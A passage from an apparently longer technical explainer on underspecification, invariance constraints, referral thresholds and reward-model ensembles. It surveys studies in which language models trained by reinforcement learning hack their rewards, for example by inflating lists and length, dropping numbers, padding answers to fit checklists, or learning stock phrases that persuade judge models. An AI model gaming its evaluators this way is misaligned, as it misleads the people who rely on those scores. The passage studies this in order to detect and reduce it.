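If the failure comes from underspecification, some model in F*, the set of nearly best models, meets the requirement. Its risk is at most R_min + ε, so the constraint raises the minimum risk by no more than ε. If the failure is structural, every model in F* violates the requirement, so the constraint raises the minimum risk by more than ε. The skin-cancer network that can only get from 85% to 90% accuracy by using surgical ink would lose those five points if it had to ignore the ink. In practice, training may also fail to find the best model that meets the constraint, which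 raises the risk further.

The kidney model performed no worse on held-out data when D'Amour and colleagues trained it without timestamps. It scored 0.368, where higher is better, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the versions with timestamps. The researchers could still recover the time of day from the new model with 85% accuracy, presumably because other entries in the records vary with the hour. The model may not use this information, but only a stress test can establish that.

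Webster and colleagues tried two ways of weakening the link between gender and occupation. One was to add copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped, so that "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". The other was to increase dropout, which disrupts associations between words in general. These are the results for BERT Large:

| Measure | Original | More dropout | Swapped words |
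|---|---|---|---|
| Gender correlation, pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gender correlation, similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Task score, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Task score, similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

Swapping words barely lowered performance on either task, which suggests that the models hardly needed the gender link to do well. Dropout lowered performance more, and the similarity score with dropout varied widely between runs. On ALBERT Large, though, dropout reduced the pronoun correlation from 0.50 to 0.21, while performance fell by one point.

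The swaps worked best on the words they covered. The list contained nouns such as "man" and "woman" but no personal names, and the DisCo count for names hardly fell. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped only names beginning with A to M, choosing each replacement's gender at random. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z, so some of the benefit carried over. Further training on only the swapped sentences sometimes reversed the link between gender and occupation.

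Swapping a word is easy, but no simple program can rewrite a product review so that only its mood changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, looked for a constraint that doesn't need such rewritten examples. They start from an exact version of the requirement. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if

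f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody observes both versions of a real review, but the requirement has consequences that ordinary data can reveal. These depend on what causes what:

- If the label shapes the text, as when a product's category shapes its reviews, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label.
- If the text shapes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the predictions must be independent of Z overall. This holds if a common cause links Z and the label, but not if the link comes from how the examples were selected.

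During training, a program measures how far the predictions depart from the appropriate condition and adds a multiple of that distance to the loss.

Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. In one experiment, a model had to tell from a review whether a product carried the tag "Clothing". The researchers chose the training data so that 30% of the positive reviews and 70% of the negative ones were about clothing. A perfect classifier would match those rates, which satisfies the first condition but violates the second, because the second requires it to say "clothing" equally often in both groups. A classifier that met the second condition would get at least 20% of the reviews wrong. In the experiment, the mismatched penalty even made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

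With the right penalty, Veitch and colleagues trained models that were more accurate when the link between mood and label changed, but somewhat less accurate on ordinary test data. That loss is expected when correcting a structural failure, because mood alone predicts the label 70% of the time in the training data, and a model that ignores it loses useful information. Without a penalty, the model that predicted helpfulness did worse than chance once the link had reversed strongly enough.

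A constraint can also remove useful information. Enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, but a model that is strictly invariant to mood can't use the extra detail that enthusiasm produces. At the extreme, a model that gives every input the same answer is perfectly invariant but useless, and Veitch and colleagues got such a model when they made the penalty too strong on a sentence-pair task.

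Meeting the measurable condition doesn't guarantee invariance either, because changing the mood could raise the predictions for some reviews and lower them for others while leaving the overall distribution the same. The engineer still has to name the irrelevant feature, record it in the training data and know the direction of cause and effect.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A model that can't meet every requirement may still be useful if it refers to a person the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a wrong automatic answer is ten times as bad as a referral, and the person is always right. If a referral has a loss of 1, an automatic answer with confidence p has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so the model should refer every case with p below 90%.

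The invented figures below compare the network's calibration on 1,000 retina scans from a familiar camera and 1,000 from a new one. The network is calibrated on scans from the familiar camera, but on those from the new one, the answers it gives with 97% confidence are right only 80% of the time.

| | Familiar camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Answered automatically, at 97% confidence | 800 | 700 |
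| Wrong automatic answers | 24 | 140 |
| Referred, at 70% confidence | 200 | 300 |
| Total cost | 440 | 1,700 |
| Cost of referring every scan | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The network lets through nearly six times as many errors on scans from the new camera, even though it refers more of them. The hospital would do better to refer every scan. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because the 140 wrong answers have the same confidence as the 560 right ones, so any threshold that catches the wrong answers refers every scan.

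A threshold that suits one network may not suit its replacement. D'Amour and colleagues found that retina networks trained with different seeds differed in calibration on the unfamiliar camera. A hospital that retrains its network would therefore have to recheck the threshold on labelled scans from that camera.

Referral can also depend on whether other equally good models would disagree. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) estimates this from a single trained network. The method finds directions in which the weights can change while the training loss stays nearly the same, then measures how strongly such changes would affect the prediction for a new input. In the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₂ was always 0 in training, so changing w₂ does not affect the training loss, but it changes a new prediction in proportion to x₂. The warning score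 is therefore 0 for an input with x₂ = 0, as in training, and 10 for one with x₂ = 10, even if the model's prediction looks normal.

This method explores only models close to one trained network, so it can miss differences between separately trained ones. It also can't flag an error that all the models share. The hospital can look for those errors by having a person check a random sample of the scans the network answered by itself. In a sample of 50, the person would find one or two wrong answers on average with the familiar camera, and about ten with the new one.

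## Disagreement between reward models trained on the same preferences

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the work on ensembles with the work on underspecification in a study of reward models, which score the answers of language models. The Google team, which included D'Amour and Heller, trained reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they often favoured different answers when used to improve a language model. Averaging several of them helped, but it could not remove the errors they all made.

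### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Human raters read a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and mark the one they prefer. The reward model r gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

If answer B scores 2 and answer A scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is 73%. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability it gives to the raters' actual choices. Held-out accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the model scores the rater's preferred answer higher.

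Only the difference between the scores matters, so a model could add 10 to every score for a prompt without changing any prediction. This causes trouble when engineers combine two models by taking the lower score for each answer. If one model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 13, 12 and 11, the lower score always comes from the first model, and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

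### Optimizing against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, by maximizing

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is its starting version, and λ sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5. The overrated answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when λ = 0.05.

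Both methods shift the reward model's inputs from the fixed set of answers that raters compared toward answers with unusually high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. If 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow independent bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the top score will be too high by 1.77 on average. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the real quality stagnates or falls.

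Reinforcement learning usually moves the language model further from its starting point than best-of-n does. The KL divergence under best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.2 for 64 answers, whereas reinforcement learning with a small λ produced values well above that in these experiments.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, with five different random seeds at each of three sizes. The seed determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each pretrained network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models learned from labels for factual consistency instead of preferences.

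The table shows the first two tasks, with the standard deviation of the accuracy in brackets. The last two columns show how often two reward models chose the same answer from a set of 16.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
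| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time, at every size and on both tasks. As in the BERT experiments, models from the same pretraining run were more alike. Larger models were more accurate, but they agreed hardly any more across pretraining runs and agreed less within the same run.

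When reward models choose different answers, little harm is done if those answers are about equally good, so it also helps to compare their scores. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 higher on average than a single random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run scored those picks only 1.96 higher, and models from other runs scored them 1.68 higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring, compared with about a fifth for the smallest models. The true loss could be larger, since all these models were trained on the same preferences and may overrate the same answers.

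The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged more when the penalty on drift was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

### Ensembles over pretraining and fine-tuning seeds

The researchers built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of a pretraining ensemble came from five different pretraining runs, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The researchers used the reward models to select the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers, taking the mean score for ensembles. The table shows how often a larger reward model, with a held-out accuracy of 79.5% on Reddit summaries, scored the selected answer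 above an ordinary answer from the starting language model.

| Task | Parameters per model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
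| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining ensembles did best in every row of the table. It's unclear from the table whether it's better to train five models or one larger model, a question that also came up for image classifiers. Five 220-million-parameter models did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model, although together they have more parameters. Five 770-million-parameter models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and slightly better on the assistant task.

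How the scores were combined mattered less. Besides the mean, the researchers tried the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of answers the ensemble members disagree about. For the largest pretraining ensembles on Reddit summaries, win rates ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smallest models on that task.

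In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed reward hacking. These are the evaluator's average scores for the assistant task when the smallest reward models guided the training:

| Penalty λ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model made little difference. As the penalty weakened, the single model's result fell first, then the fine-tuning ensemble's, and finally the pretraining ensemble's. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the pretraining ensemble was still improving at the weakest penalty tested. On Reddit summaries at that size and penalty, however, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same (2.37 and 2.36), and both clearly beat the single model (1.73).

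The evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed mistakes they shared. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those preferences, judge which of two answers was better. Its verdicts confirmed that ensembles beat single models but also revealed more reward hacking in reinforcement learning. On the assistant task, its verdicts on best-of-32 showed no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble.

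Pretraining a language model several times is expensive, so the better-performing ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately, are impractical for most developers. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its Gemma 3 models using a cheaper alternative that averages the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that research on this method had covered only models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so it would leave out the variety from separate pretraining, which helped most in their tests.

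### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which the trained language models' answers came to differ sharply from the training data even with ensembles.

On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning with the pretraining ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but the trained model took both far beyond anything in the data. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with little information is unlikely to contradict the article, and every reward model gave such summaries high scores. This may be why ensembles improved the news results only slightly.

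The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend research on methods that account for distance from the training data, as SNGP does for classifiers.

### What averaging can remove

A short calculation shows how much an ensemble can gain. Suppose each of n reward models makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation c. One can think of each error as a shared part with variance cs² and an individual part with variance (1 − c)s². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

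variance of the average error = s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

For s = 1, c = 0.5 and n = 5, the variance is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In the earlier example with 16 equally good answers, the winner's score would then be too high by 1.37 on average instead of 1.77. Even with unlimited models, the variance would be 0.5 and the excess 1.25, so five models already provide most of the possible benefit. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that every model shares, such as scoring lists one point too high.

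Disagreement between the members reveals only the individual part of their error. In the example, the members' scores for an answer vary around their average with an expected variance of 0.4, which is exactly the part that averaging removes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared part. If five models all give an answer a score of 7, its true quality might be 7, or it might be 5 with a shared error of 2.

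Methods that use disagreement between reward models as a warning can miss errors the models share. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identically configured reward models on Google's Gemma 2B and found that they gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Part of the spread can come from the arbitrary constant in the Bradley–Terry formula, which doesn't affect rankings. Their method penalizes drift from the starting model more heavily for answers on which the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice among three answers, it cut the risk of ending up worse than the starting model from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation drew errors that were zero on average, so it didn't test a shared bias, which would not trigger the extra penalty.

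Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, study ensembles that average the scores of n reward models drawn at random from a training procedure. They prove that if the reinforcement learning problem is solved exactly with the ensemble's score, the true reward of the resulting language model approaches a limit as n increases. That limit is the true reward obtained by optimizing against r̄, the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce. The bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many models. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, r̄ equals the true reward r*, and the ensemble converges to the result of optimizing r*. It converges to the result of optimizing a biased reward if the models share a bias.

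The theorem is consistent with the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. A fine-tuning ensemble averages only over fine-tuning seeds, so its r̄ keeps the errors from its one pretrained network. A pretraining ensemble averages over those errors too, but not over errors caused by the preference data or design that all its members share. The theorem is less informative about an ensemble of five because its bound contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest possible score. With m = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is nearly five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran no experiments on ensembles.

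### Reward models and judges from different developers

If shared pretraining causes shared errors, ensemble members built on language models from different developers might be more independent. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the starting model affects a reward model's scores. They built reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, trained them on the same preferences with the same settings, and used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about love and relationships lower.

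With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and even that was not enough for reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The result shows that reward models can differ systematically as well as randomly, though one-word answers are a narrow test.

Models from different developers still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were general models prompted to act as judges, not trained reward models. They decided whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the variance formula, nine such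 judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Some pairs were ambiguous, but difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall relative to independent judges. On a separate test that compared pairs of answers, which is much closer to what a reward model does, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

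More complex ways of combining the judges have helped little. Kohli found that established methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing the best of 32 solutions to school maths problems, and none clearly beat the plain average of five judges. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of problems with a correct final choice by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model that wrote the solutions was very weak, so the size of the gain may be different with better models.

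Judges can also share an error because they all receive the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical questions, rewarding its answers according to a checklist for each question. They then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare its answers with those from before the training. The judges favoured the new answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the checklist, but favoured the old answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

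About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Adding more judges with the same checklists would not have corrected this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but the judges without a checklist also favoured the old answers in the other three settings.

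In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested a mixed ensemble during training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved school maths problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four models from different developers, including the model in training, assigned to "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with long enough training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge. The reward was smoother with four judges, but the model still learned stock phrases that led most of them to score a solution as correct.

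When the model in training was the only judge, the collapse largely disappeared once the researchers put the correct answer into the judge's instructions for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable with correct answers for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly with 1%. These answers provide outside evidence that an ensemble's scores lack. Such evidence is unusually easy to obtain in school maths because every problem has a single number as its answer.
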